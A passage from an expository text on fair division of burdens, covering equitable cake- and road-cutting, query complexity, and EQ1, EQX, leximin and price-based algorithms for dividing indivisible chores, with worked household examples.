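| Freya's knife | Freya's disutility | Gus's knife | Hana's knife |
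|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | 2.4 km | 2.67 km |
| 3 km | 9 | 3.9 km | 4.69 km |
| 4 km | 16 | 5.6 km | 8.17 km |
| 4.14 km | 17.2 | 5.86 km | 10 km |

This version requires everyone to mind every part of the road at least a little. Erel Segal-Halevi and Balázs Sziklai independently found a more complicated version that doesn't. Both give exact equality in theory, but people can't adjust knives continuously and without error, so a practical procedure has to work in separate steps.

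### Asking questions

Researchers study such procedures with the *Robertson–Webb model*, in which a mediator who doesn't know anyone's disutilities can ask two kinds of question. *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (2025) defines both kinds for cake. In an *evaluation query*, a person states her value for a given stretch. In a *cut query*, she marks where a stretch with a given starting point and value would end. The number of queries measures how much work a procedure takes.

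Two queries are enough to divide a road between two people without envy. Gus marks his halfway point at 5 km, and Freya values the burden of the first half at 25, so she takes it. Gus then bears 50, twice as much as Freya. If Freya takes the near end, any cut between 5 km and 7.07 km is envy-free, but only the cut at 6.18 km gives them equal burdens. A mediator can therefore easily find an envy-free cut but can't count on finding the equal one.

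Procaccia and Wang (2017) prove in *A Lower Bound for Equitable Cake Cutting* that no finite procedure always finds an exactly equitable division, even if a person's share can consist of separate pieces.

Brânzei and Nisan's argument for two people with connected shares shows how this can happen. Suppose a mediator has found two possible cuts, one giving the two people disutilities of 55 and 56 out of 100, and the other giving them 56 and 55. The equal cut lies between them. Whatever cut query the mediator makes next, some disutilities fit all the answers so far and still leave the mediator without an equal cut. The smallest gap available is still at least a hundredth of what it was before the query, so it can shrink very quickly but never reaches zero.

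This argument tailors the disutilities to each procedure, so one might suspect that only contrived cases cause trouble. Chèze (2019), in *Cake cutting*, answers this with a simple example, for a mediator who can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare answers. On a road of length one, one person minds every part equally, and the other's disutility up to x is x⁵. The equal cut t satisfies

t⁵ + t = 1, which simplifies to t³ + t² = 1,

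so t is about 0.755. Each answer is either a number the mediator could already calculate or a new fifth root. Galois theory, which studies the solutions of polynomial equations, shows that no combination of such numbers under the four operations can solve this cubic equation.

### Getting close enough

A division is *ε-equitable* if no two people's burdens differ by more than ε. For two people, the mediator can find one by repeatedly halving the range of possible burden levels. The mediator picks a level, asks Freya to mark a stretch from the start that would be that burdensome to her, and asks Gus how burdensome the rest would be to him. If Gus's figure is higher, the mediator raises the level, and otherwise lowers it.

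| Level | Freya's mark | Gus's disutility for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.07 km | 29.3 |
| 25 | 5 km | 50 |
| 37.5 | 6.12 km | 38.8 |

After six questions, the gap is 1.3 points. If Gus hated a short stretch that Freya hardly minded, the mediator would also have to halve the range of his figures, which might double the number of steps.

For n people, Cechlárová and Pillárová found a procedure in 2012 that takes on the order of

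n(log n + log(1/ε))

queries, where the total disutility is set to one. The shares are connected, and for cake they are also proportional. "On the order of" hides a constant factor. If that factor is one and we use logarithms to base two, five people would need about 45 questions for a gap of at most one point in 100, and about 61 for a tenth of a point. Making the result ten times as precise adds only three or four questions per person.

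Procaccia and Wang's lower bound on the number of questions is on the order of log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε), so no procedure can do much better for a fixed number of people. But the bound doesn't grow with n, so large groups might need far fewer questions than current procedures use. For two people with connected shares, Brânzei and Nisan prove that the right order is log(1/ε).

The impossibility of exact equality therefore matters little in practice. Few people could tell a burden of 38.2 from one of 38.3, and the uncertainty in their answers will usually be larger than the error from stopping early.

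Dividing a cake among n people with exact proportionality takes on the order of n log n queries, according to *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (2026). Exact envy-freeness long seemed to need far more queries, since the first bound that depended only on n, from 2016, was a tower of six n's. In October 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki reduced this to roughly n³⁰ on average with a randomised procedure in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*. A month later, *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) gave a procedure that needs no randomness and takes on the order of n⁶ log n queries.

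If people want connected shares and can accept a small error, equality is easier to reach than envy-freeness. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) proves that for seven or more people, a deterministic procedure for approximate envy-freeness needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/3) queries, where ε is the allowed error. Making ε 1,000 times smaller multiplies that bound by ten, while for equality it adds about ten queries per person.

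| Standard | Exact, with any shares | Within ε, with connected shares |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | n log n | n log n, and exact |
| Envy-freeness | At most n⁶ log n | At least ε^(−1/3) for seven or more people |
| Equality | Impossible | At most n(log n + log(1/ε)) |

The figures for envy-freeness may not hold for burdens, because its inequalities reverse.

These low counts for equality depend on choosing each question based on earlier answers. In *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Nisan (2017) show that no fixed number of rounds of short messages is enough for even two people to find a nearly equal connected division at every error level, however small. A group that wants everyone to answer at once, perhaps to discourage misreporting, has to ask for more detail. Each person could divide the whole road into small pieces that she minds equally, and a computer could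 then calculate the cuts. This takes on the order of n/ε queries, or hundreds of marks per person for an error of one point.

The work grows even faster if a longer stretch can be less bad than a shorter one. Barman and Verma's algorithm tries many levels of disutility and checks which stretches come close to each. For a 10 km road, an error of one point and disutilities that change about as fast as Freya's, it would place possible cuts every 6.25 m. Each person would then have to evaluate about 1.3 million stretches, so the algorithm is practical only if a computer can calculate the disutilities from a formula.

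For an ordinary road, it is usually enough to ask how bad each kilometre is and treat the kilometres as separate divisible tasks. Freya would answer 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and Gus would answer 10 each time. The linear program then gives Freya the first six kilometres and 4/23 of the seventh. The program assumes she minds every part of the seventh kilometre equally, which isn't quite true, but the actual disutilities are still close, at 38.1 for Freya and 38.3 for Gus.

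## Dividing tasks that cannot be split

Suppose Ana and Ben have four tasks to divide, and one person has to do each task alone.

| | Bathroom | Kitchen | Windows | Bins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

There are sixteen ways to assign the tasks, and none gives Ana and Ben the same disutility. We don't have to check all sixteen to see this. If Ana does a set of tasks S, Ben bears 18 minus his disutility for S, so equality requires

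c_Ana(S) + c_Ben(S) = 18.

Adding the two ratings for each task gives 14, 11, 6 and 5, and no combination of these numbers adds up to 18. The closest totals are 17 and 19, which each leave a gap of one point.

A longer list of tasks can be divided in more ways, so if the ratings are whole numbers, one division may give everyone the same disutility. If the ratings are precise measurements, an exact match would be unlikely.

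### Why equal divisions are hard to find

For two people, a short program can determine whether an equal division exists. It goes through the tasks one at a time and keeps a list of the combined totals it can reach. If each person has 100 points, the list never has more than 201 entries, however many tasks there are. For three people, the program has to track three burdens at once, which allows about a million combinations, and for ten people the number rises to about 10²⁰.

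Freeman and colleagues show that the general problem of deciding whether an equal division exists is *strongly NP-complete*, even when everyone has the same disutilities. We can quickly check whether a proposed division is equal, but no known method quickly decides in every case whether one exists. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when the ratings are modest whole numbers.

The proof uses a problem called 3-Partition. We have 3r numbers that add up to rB, and want to sort them into r groups that each add up to B. The usual version restricts the sizes of the numbers so that every group must contain three of them. We can turn each number into a task that r people all rate at that number. Their burdens always add up to rB, so an equal division gives each person exactly B. A fast method for finding equal divisions would therefore also solve 3-Partition, which is strongly NP-complete.

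A household can often ignore this difficulty. Five people can divide eight tasks in 390,625 ways, which a computer can list in moments, but they can divide twenty tasks in about 95 trillion ways. As we saw with levelling down, an exactly equal division can be much worse for everyone than a slightly unequal one, so it may not be worth finding.

### Equality up to one task

A more realistic goal is to allow a gap no larger than a single task. A division is *equitable up to one task* (EQ1) if, for all agents i and k with A_i not empty,

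c_i(A_i \ {j}) ≤ c_k(A_k) for some task j in A_i.

Here A_i \ {j} is agent i's share without task j. A division is *equitable up to any task* (EQX) if the same inequality holds for every task j in A_i that agent i minds. The removal is only a way of measuring the gap, and agents still do all their tasks.

With additive disutilities, EQ1 limits the gap between two people to the disutility of the most unpleasant task in the worse-off person's share. EQX limits it to the disutility of the least unpleasant task she minds, which can be much stricter. Suppose one person has two tasks, with disutilities of 30 and 1, while another person's total disutility is 5. The division is EQ1, because removing the first task would leave her with only 1, but it isn't EQX, because she would still have 30 if the second were removed instead.

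### The greedy procedure

Unlike exact equality, EQX is always possible when disutility is additive. Freeman and colleagues achieve it with a simple procedure they adapted from a method for goods.

1. Find the person with the least disutility so far. If several people tie, choose any of them.
2. Have her take the remaining task that she dislikes most.
3. Repeat until no tasks remain.

Here is how it works for Ana and Ben if Ana goes first.

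| Who takes a task | Task | Ana's disutility | Ben's disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bathroom | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | Kitchen | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | Windows | 8 | 9 |
| Ana | Bins | 10 | 9 |

The proof that the result is always EQX starts with ℓ, the last task that agent i took. Just before she took it, nobody had less disutility than she did. The other agents' disutility can only have grown since then, so c_i(A_i \ {ℓ}) ≤ c_k(A_k) for every other agent k. She always chose the most unpleasant remaining task, so ℓ is the least unpleasant task in her share. Removing any other task would reduce her disutility at least as much, so the inequality holds for every task she has.

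EQX has an advantage over EFX, its counterpart for envy, because EFX can be impossible for any number of people from four up (He and Tao, 2026, *EFX for Additive Chores*).

The way ties are broken can affect the result. Ben rates the windows and the bins equally, and if he takes the bins instead, the final burdens are 11 and 9. If he goes first and takes the bathroom, the burdens are 8 for Ana and 9 for him. It is worth running the procedure with each way of breaking the ties and keeping the best result.

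The procedure can also miss an equal division. If two people both rate five tasks at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the procedure gives them burdens of 7 and 5. Each would have a burden of 6 if one person did the two larger tasks and the other did the three smaller ones.

People take the tasks they hate most first because this leaves small tasks until the end, when they are useful for evening out the burdens. If the least burdened person instead takes the task she minds *least*, the result is still EQ1, because removing her last task brings her down to the others' level or below. In the example, this rule leads to 7 for Ana and 9 for Ben, which is better for Ana than 10 and 9 and no worse for Ben.

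But the gentler rule can leave a large task until last. If two people both rate three tasks at 1, 1 and 10, each takes a small task, and then one also takes the large one. Their totals are 11 and 1, compared with 10 and 2 under the original procedure.

### Checking a finished division

Someone who receives a finished rota can check whether it is EQ1 or EQX without knowing how it was made. They first find the total disutility of each person's share and note the lowest total in the group. The rota is EQ1 if each person's total, minus the largest rating in her share, is no higher than the lowest total. It is EQX if the same is true when they subtract her smallest rating above zero instead.

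| Ana does | Ana bears | Ben bears | Worse-off person without largest task | Worse-off person without smallest task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bins | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 | EQX |
| Bathroom, kitchen | 13 | 6 | 5 | 8 | EQ1 only |
| Windows, bins | 5 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Neither |

Of the sixteen divisions, eight are EQ1, and four of those are also EQX. The four are the ones in which each person does one big job and one small one. EQ1 is a weak guarantee when there are only a few large tasks. In the second row, for example, Ana bears more than twice as much disutility as Ben.

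### When some people enjoy a task

So far we have assumed that nobody likes any of the tasks. When some items are pleasant, we can narrow a gap by removing either an unpleasant item from the worse-off person's share or a pleasant one from the better-off person's. EQ1 requires that at least one such removal closes the gap, and EQX requires that every such removal does.

Exact equality can be impossible when one person likes every item and another dislikes them all. *Equitable Allocation for Mixtures of Goods and Chores* (Hosseini and Sethia, 2025) shows that even EQ1 can fail in this case. Suppose Ana loses one point from each of two dog walks, while Ben gains one point from each.

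| Walks Ana does | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Utilities after removing one walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1, or −1 and 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 |

Ana is still worse off than Ben in every case. I doubt many people would object if Ben did both walks, since Ana could share in his advantage only by doing something she dislikes. A group with a problem like this would do better to let people do the tasks they enjoy than to look for equality.

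Hosseini and Sethia also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an EQ1 division exists for a mixture of goods and chores. They start with whole numbers that add up to 2T and ask whether we can split them into two groups that each total T. Each number becomes an item that two people value at that number and two others value at zero. Four extra items are each worth T to the second pair and −3T to the first.

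If the second pair take all the extra items, one of them has a disutility of at least 2T, and still has at least T after losing one item. Each of the first pair must therefore have at least T, which is possible only if the numbers split into two sets with equal sums. The numbers must still split this way if the first pair take some of the extra items.

This kind of hardness depends on large numbers. Hosseini and Sethia describe a program that can handle a small group with modest whole-number ratings. It adds items one at a time and records the possible combinations of utilities, along with the least valuable good and the least unpleasant chore in each share. This is enough to test for EQX, and the program can also find the EQX division that is best for the worst-off person.

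In November 2025, Hosseini and colleagues proved that, even when people disagree about individual items, an EQ1 division always exists if disutility is additive and either everyone finds the complete list a burden or everyone finds it a benefit. A household can therefore include cooking and gardening on its rota even if some members enjoy them, as long as everyone would find doing the whole rota a burden. The result doesn't cover the dog walks example, because Ana and Ben disagree about whether the two walks together are a benefit or a burden.

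Their method resembles the greedy procedure, but before each step it checks whether one person could take all the remaining tasks and end up with no more disutility than the least burdened person has now, ignoring one of those tasks if necessary. If so, that person takes them all and the procedure ends. Otherwise, the least burdened person takes a task that she doesn't enjoy.

Suppose Carla, Dev and Eva have these disutilities, where a negative number means that someone enjoys the task.

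| | Cooking | Gardening | Cleaning | Bins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Dev | 4 | −3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Eva | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Carla might first take the bins, then Dev the cleaning and Eva the gardening, which gives them disutilities of 3, 5 and 3. Carla then takes the remaining task, cooking, because it brings her disutility down to 1. This division is EQ1, because Dev and Eva have one task each and would have no disutility without it. But Dev would have enjoyed the gardening that Eva is doing, so the group may want to look for swaps afterwards.

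The guarantee doesn't extend to EQX. *Nearly Equitable Allocations Beyond Additivity and Monotonicity* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three items. With the signs reversed, two people each assign a heavy task a disutility of 100. There are also two small tasks. Each person enjoys one of them by a point and dislikes the other by a point, and the one that the first person enjoys is the one that the second dislikes.

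Whoever does the heavy task is about 100 points worse off than the other person. If she also does the small task she dislikes, removing it barely narrows the gap. If the other person does that task instead, he enjoys it, and removing it from his share also barely narrows the gap. EQX is therefore impossible, but the division is EQ1 if each person does the small task they enjoy.

People may also agree on which items are good and which are bad, but disagree on whether the complete list is worth having. For example, everyone might like the free tickets and dislike the cleaning that comes with them, but only some might think the tickets are worth the cleaning. Hosseini and Sethia show that EQ1 is always possible in this case. At each step, whoever is worst off takes her favourite remaining good. When no goods are left, whoever is best off at each step takes the remaining chore she dislikes most.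 For two people with additive utilities, Barman and colleagues have a fast method that achieves EQX.

### When tasks affect one another

The greedy procedure relies on additivity, which fails if, for example, two errands lie on the same route. Barman and colleagues found a way to achieve EQX without additivity, and their result applies to burdens as long as adding a task never makes a share less unpleasant.

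The least burdened person takes tasks until she bears more than the next least burdened person. She then returns any task she can give up while still bearing more than that person. This repeats until every task is assigned. Each round either raises somebody's disutility or assigns all the remaining tasks, so the process eventually ends.

Suppose Ben already bears a disutility of 7 and Ana has no tasks. She rates a trip to the post office at 5 and a trip to the market at 8, but both at only 9 because the post office is on the way. Suppose she takes the post office and then the market. Without the post office she would still bear 8, which is more than Ben's 7, so she returns it and Ben is next to take a task.

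The number of rounds can grow with the size of the disutilities, so the method may be slow when the disutilities are large. Barman and colleagues also describe a faster version that allows a small percentage error.

Tasks may also have a natural order, such as houses along a street or hours in a day, and people may want consecutive ones. Bilò, Loebl and Vinci prove in *Approximately Envy-free and Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations* that an EQ1 division that gives each person consecutive tasks still always exists if extra tasks never make anyone better off. The task removed to satisfy EQ1 can even be limited to one at either end of a person's stretch, so that the remaining tasks stay consecutive.

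Their proof uses a variant of Sperner's lemma to find cuts that may fall inside a task, then moves each cut to a nearby boundary between tasks. A program can calculate a division by searching for cuts and a level of disutility t such that each person's stretch gives her at least t, but would give her at most t if one of its end tasks were removed. Any two people are then equal up to one task, because removing that task from either person's stretch leaves her with no more disutility than the other.

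An extra task sometimes helps. Someone who would otherwise wait between two jobs might prefer a third job in the gap. Bilò and colleagues could handle this only by allowing the removal of one task from each of the two shares they were comparing. In their November 2025 paper, Hosseini and colleagues show that a single removal is enough if no share is ever pleasant.

For n people, the method repeatedly finds the person and group of tasks that would leave that person with the lowest disutility, and gives that person those tasks. It only considers groups that leave at least n − 1 tasks unassigned. When exactly n − 1 tasks remain, everyone except the last person to receive tasks gets one.

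If the last person to take a group of tasks bears disutility θ, everyone else bears at most θ before the final handout and at least θ after it, so everyone is within one task of θ. The method has to consider every possible group of tasks, about a million for twenty tasks and about a trillion for forty. Nobody has yet found a fast method for this case.

In the most general case, a person may like a task as part of one share and dislike it as part of another. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an EQ1 division still exists for two people who both find the complete list a burden. To find it, we put the tasks in a line in any order and start with Ben doing everything. We then move tasks from Ben to Ana one at a time, starting from the left, and stop as soon as Ana's burden exceeds Ben's.

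Let e be the last task we moved, S the tasks Ana had before that move, and R the tasks Ben has left after it. There are two possibilities.

- If c_Ana(S) ≤ c_Ben(R), the division after the move is EQ1, because removing e from Ana's share closes the gap.
- If c_Ana(S) > c_Ben(R), the division before the move is EQ1, because removing e from Ben's share closes the gap.

This is the whole-task version of the single cut on Freya and Gus's road. The difference between the burdens may jump past zero, but moving a single task causes the jump. With the bathroom, kitchen, windows and bins in that order, moving the kitchen from Ben to Ana changes Ana's burden from 8 to 13 and Ben's from 12 to 6. The division into 8 and 12 is EQ1 because without the kitchen, Ben's burden would be 6, which is less than Ana's 8. The greedy procedure gave a smaller gap, so the sweep is mainly useful when the ratings aren't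 additive or when people want consecutive tasks.

With three people, the guarantee disappears. Hosseini and colleagues give an example that we can read as five identical shifts, with these disutilities.

| Number of shifts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second person | 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first two people like getting out of the house for a shift or two but soon get tired. All three assign a disutility of 5 to the complete set of shifts. If the first person does three shifts and the second does two, their disutilities are 1 and −1, while the third person, who does none, has a disutility of 0. The third person is worse off than the second but has no shift to remove, and removing one of the second person's shifts would make her even happier. This division is therefore not EQ1, and neither is any other.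 For three or more people with disutilities like these, deciding whether an EQ1 division exists is NP-complete.

### Tasks that only some people can do

All the guarantees so far assume that anyone can do any task. In practice, a task may require a licence or have to be done by someone nearby. *Fair Orientations* considers such restrictions. In its example, the railway between two cities needs maintenance, and one of the two local authorities has to do it.

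With restrictions like this, even EQ1 can be impossible when disutility is additive and everyone dislikes every task they can do. Suppose six railway lines connect four cities, one line for each pair, and a seventh line connects two other cities only to each other. Each line is equally burdensome to the two cities it connects.

One of the last two cities has nothing to do, because the other maintains their only line. But four cities have to maintain six lines, so at least one of them maintains two or more. Even without one of those lines, that city would have more work than the city with none. The greedy procedure fails here because the least burdened city isn't allowed to take any of the remaining work.

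Comparing only cities that are connected to each other would help in this example. Two of the four cities could maintain two lines each and the other two one each, which is EQ1 within that group. But if another line that nobody minds maintaining joined the two groups, all six cities would be connected and EQ1 would again be impossible.

The paper also proves that deciding whether an equal, EQ1 or EQX division exists is NP-complete under such restrictions. It remains NP-complete even if exactly two people can do each task, no two people have more than one task in common, and everyone has the same total. In the proof for exact equality, two people, P and Q, each share one task with every other person. In an equal division, each of the others has to do exactly one of their two tasks, and P or Q does the other one. P and Q can then have equal burdens only if a given list of numbers can be split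 into two groups with the same sum.

Restrictions reduce the number of divisions to search. If only two people can do each of twenty tasks, there are about a million possible divisions, and a computer can try them all. If none is EQ1, the group can check who has too little to do and whether that person could learn one of the others' tasks.

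## Avoiding divisions that are equal but wasteful

The greedy procedure always produces an EQX division, but it can give someone a task that another person would mind less. Freeman and colleagues give an example of how badly this can turn out. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide three tasks that can't be split.

| | p | q | r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 50 | 50 | 102 |
| Ben | 97 | 4 | 1 | 102 |

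There are eight ways to assign the tasks.

| Ana does | Ana bears | Ben bears | EQ1 | EQX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 102 | no | no |
| p | 2 | 5 | yes | no |
| q | 50 | 98 | yes | no |
| r | 50 | 101 | yes | no |
| p, q | 52 | 1 | no | no |
| p, r | 52 | 4 | yes | no |
| q, r | 100 | 97 | yes | yes |
| p, q, r | 102 | 0 | no | no |

The greedy procedure leads to the only EQX division, in which Ana bears 100 and Ben bears 97. If they swapped all their tasks, Ana would bear 2 and Ben would bear 5.

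The gap is three points in both cases. With burdens of 2 and 5, Ben is worse off, and removing his smallest task takes away only one point, which doesn't close the gap. With burdens of 100 and 97, Ana is worse off, and removing either of her tasks takes away 50 points, which is more than enough. EQX allows a gap as large as the smallest task that the worse-off person minds, so it is easier to satisfy when all of that person's tasks are very burdensome.

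So there may be no division that is both EQX and Pareto optimal, even for two people with the same total. Freeman and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a division exists is strongly NP-hard. Their proof again uses 3-Partition, with even numbers that add up to rB and must be split into r groups that each add up to B. For each of r people, there is one task that she rates at 1 and everyone else finds terrible. For one extra person, there are two tasks that everyone else finds terrible, and he rates them at 1 and B.

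In any division that is both EQX and Pareto optimal, all these people do their own tasks. The extra person would still bear B without his smaller task, so everyone else must bear at least B. Their own tasks contribute only 1 each, so each of them needs even numbers that add up to at least B − 1. Since B is also even, those numbers must add up to at least B. The numbers total rB, so each of them gets numbers that add up to exactly B, which solves the original problem.

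### What leximin guarantees

Leximin avoids the bad outcome for Ana and Ben because it minimises the largest burden, then the second largest, and so on. It selects the division with burdens of 2 and 5. Its result is always Pareto optimal, because any division that helped someone and hurt nobody would rank higher under leximin.

Leximin also finds an equal division whenever a Pareto optimal one exists. Suppose everyone bears disutility t in such a division. Leximin can't leave anyone with more than t, and if it left someone with less, the equal division would not be Pareto optimal.

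For goods, Freeman and colleagues prove in their earlier paper that leximin always gives an EQX division if everyone places some value on every good. Suppose one person had less than another even after we removed some good from the other's share. Giving her that good would make her better off and still leave the other person with more than she had before. The new division would therefore rank higher under leximin.

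The proof requires her to want the good. Suppose one person wants three goods that nobody else values, and two other people both want the same other three. Pareto optimality requires giving the first person all three of her goods. One of the others then gets at most one good, so the division isn't even EQ1.

With chores, leximin can fail EQ1 even when everyone dislikes every task. Here is Freeman and colleagues' example, with names added.

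| | w | x | y | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| Eva | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

If Carla does w, Dev does x and y, and Eva does z, they bear disutilities of 1, 4 and 2. No other division keeps everyone at 4 or below. Only Eva can do z within that limit, and only Dev can do x. Eva would bear 5 if she did both y and z, so Dev has to do y too. Carla has to do w, because it would take either of the others above 4.

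This is therefore the leximin division, but it isn't EQ1, because Dev would still bear 2 without one of his tasks, while Carla bears only 1. The EQ1 test counts the removed task at Dev's rating of 2, but narrowing the gap in practice would mean giving the task to someone else. Carla rates it at 5, so she would end up with 6, more than the 4 Dev bears now.

### Counting a task twice

This suggests a different test. Instead of removing a task from the worse-off person's share, we add a copy of it to the better-off person's. Freeman and colleagues call a division *equitable up to one duplicated chore* (DEQ1) if, for all agents i and k with A_i not empty,

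c_i(A_i) ≤ c_k(A_k ∪ {j}) for some task j in A_i.

It is *equitable up to any duplicated chore* (DEQX) if the inequality holds for every task j in A_i that agent i minds.

Leximin always passes the stricter test. If agent k would still bear less than agent i after receiving a copy of one of i's tasks, j, we could move j itself from i to k. Agent i would then bear less than before, and k would bear less than i used to, so the original division could not have been leximin.

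In the example, Dev bears 4. He has no complaint under DEQX, because with a copy of x or y, Carla would bear 6 and Eva at least 5. The test also gives sensible results for p, q and r. The division with burdens of 100 and 97 fails DEQX, because Ben would bear only 98 with a copy of r. The division with burdens of 2 and 5 passes, because a copy of either of Ben's tasks would raise Ana's burden to 52.

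If the person with the heaviest load asks why someone else can't take one of her tasks, a group whose division satisfies DEQX can answer that the other person would then be at least as badly off as she is now.

But DEQX can allow a very uneven division. Suppose one person rates ten small jobs at 1 each and a speech at 90, while another rates the small jobs at 10 each and doesn't mind the speech. Leximin gives the first person all ten small jobs, for a total burden of 10, and the second person only the speech, for a burden of 0. EQ1 would require the second person to do at least one small job, and each one would add 10 to the second person's burden while taking only 1 from the first's. Leximin looks better if we trust the ratings, but the second person has a reason to exaggerate how much he minds small jobs.

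DEQX without leximin also does not rule out waste. Every exactly equal division satisfies DEQX, including one in which two people each do the task they hate.

Freeman and colleagues give a quick method for DEQ1, which is to take the tasks in any order and give each one to the person who would have the smallest burden after receiving it. If we start with z and work back to w, we get the leximin division, with burdens of 1, 4 and 2. If we start with w and give it to Carla, the burdens are 1, 2 and 5. The second division is DEQ1 but not DEQX, because Dev would bear only 4 with a copy of y, one of Eva's two tasks. Trying several orders is worthwhile, since each takes almost no time.

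### Finding a division with prices

A group may still prefer EQ1 to the duplicated-chore test, because EQ1 limits the gap to the size of a task in the worse-off person's own share. Freeman and colleagues prove that an EQ1 and Pareto optimal division always exists when disutility is additive. Their algorithm gives each task a price, which we can think of as pay for doing it. The method resembles competitive division, except that people don't have to earn the same amount.

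1. Give each task to whoever minds it least, and set its price equal to that person's rating.
2. If the division isn't EQ1, find the best-off person. Move a task to her from someone who bears too much, as long as no other task would give her less disutility per unit of pay. If no direct move is possible, move tasks along a chain of people under the same condition.
3. If no chain helps, lower the prices of all the tasks held by the best-off person and the people linked to her by chains. Lower them by the same percentage until some other task becomes as good a deal for one of these people as the tasks they have. Then return to step 2.

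Each person does only the tasks that give her the lowest disutility per unit of pay at the current prices, and this keeps the division Pareto optimal. To see why, we can divide each person's ratings by her lowest disutility per unit of pay. The rescaled rating of a task then equals its price for the person doing it and is at least that high for everyone else. No other division, even one that splits tasks, can therefore have a lower weighted total. We used the same kind of weighting earlier to show that the division in which Carla envied Dev was Pareto optimal.

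Here are the steps for w, x, y and z. The prices of x, y and z remain at 2 throughout.

| Step | Price of w | Carla does | Dev does | Eva does | Burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Nothing | w, x, y | z | 0, 5, 2 |
| Move w to Carla | 1 | w | x, y | z | 1, 4, 2 |
| Lower the price of w | 0.40 | w | x, y | z | 1, 4, 2 |
| Move x to Carla | 0.40 | w, x | y | z | 6, 2, 2 |

Carla and Dev both rate w at 1, and the example starts by giving it to Dev. Carla is the best off, so she takes w, which gives her 1 point of disutility per unit of pay, compared with 2.5 for each of the other tasks. The division is then leximin, but Dev still bears too much disutility for it to be EQ1, and Carla already has the only task she would accept at these prices. When the price of w falls to 0.40, w also gives her 2.5 points of disutility per unit of pay, so she can take x. The division is now EQ1,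 because Carla would bear only 1 point without x.

This last move hardly seems like an improvement. Carla's burden rises by 5 points while Dev's falls by 2, the largest burden rises from 4 to 6, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off person grows from 3 points to 4. The division passes EQ1 only because the person who is now worst off has a large task that we can remove.

The algorithm doesn't find the best division that is both EQ1 and Pareto optimal. If Carla did x, Dev did w and y, and Eva did z, their disutilities would be 5, 3 and 2, and the division would meet both standards. The algorithm can't reach it because Carla and Dev could both gain if they were able to split x, and the prices rule out any division that could be improved by splitting chores.

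The algorithm is *pseudopolynomial*, meaning that its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of people, the number of tasks and the largest rating. Ratings must be whole numbers, and keeping them small keeps the bound low. If people rated tasks to the nearest thousandth of a point instead of the nearest point, every rating would have to be multiplied by a thousand to make it whole, and the bound would be much higher.

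To prove that the algorithm stops, Freeman and colleagues round every rating up to a power of 1 + ε, for a very small ε. The smallest burden in the group never falls. Each time a person returns to being the best off, either she has gained tasks without losing any or her burden has grown by a factor of at least 1 + ε. Since her burden can't exceed her total for all the tasks, this can happen only a limited number of times between price cuts, and the number of price cuts is also limited. To guarantee that rounding doesn't affect the result, they set ε to at most 1/(6mv³) for m tasks and a largest rating of v. For 20 tasks and a largest rating of 100, ε is at most 1/120,000,000. A larger ε greatly lowers the bound on the running time, but then the division is only approximately EQ1 and Pareto optimal. They left open whether a method exists whose running time doesn't depend so heavily on the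 size of the ratings.

### When EQ1 itself is costly

Freeman and colleagues show that a simpler method, based on the linear program for divisible tasks, can fail EQ1. The method finds the best equal division and then gives each shared task to one of the people who share it. In their example, two plumbers and a painter have the ratings below, and every way of assigning the shared tasks fails EQ1.

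| | Plumbing job | First painting job | Second painting job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plumber | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Painter | 98 | 1 | 1 |

If the plumbers split the plumbing job and the painter does all the painting, each of the three bears 2. If one plumber must do the whole plumbing job, he bears 4, the other plumber bears nothing and the painter still bears 2. Even without one of her jobs, the painter would bear 1, which is more than the idle plumber bears, so the division isn't EQ1.

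This division becomes EQ1 only if someone does a job they hate. If the idle plumber takes one of the painting jobs, the burdens become 4, 48 and 1. The total rises from 6 to 53, but the painter's burden falls by only one point. The market algorithm always satisfies EQ1, so it has to produce a division of this kind, while leximin leaves one plumber idle.

More generally, EQ1 fails whenever one person bears no disutility and another has two or more tasks that she minds. To satisfy EQ1, someone with no suitable work then has to take on unsuitable work. A group could decide that idleness is unfair in itself, but it should first consider how much waste this would cause.

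### How the algorithms did in simulations

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Freeman and colleagues tested four algorithms on 1,000 synthetic problems, each with five people and 20 chores, and on 2,613 problems that people entered on Spliddit. The Spliddit problems had two to 15 people and three to 1,100 different chores.

Exact equality was possible in fewer than 20% of the Spliddit problems and in none of the synthetic ones.

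| Algorithm | What it guarantees | What the simulations found |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy procedure | EQX | In every synthetic problem, another division helped someone and hurt nobody |
| Leximin | DEQX and Pareto optimality | Also EQX in more than 80% of the problems in each dataset |
| Market algorithm | EQ1 and Pareto optimality | Also DEQ1, but EQX and DEQX less often |
| Spliddit's lottery | Equal expected burdens | Did worse than leximin and the market algorithm, often by a wide margin |

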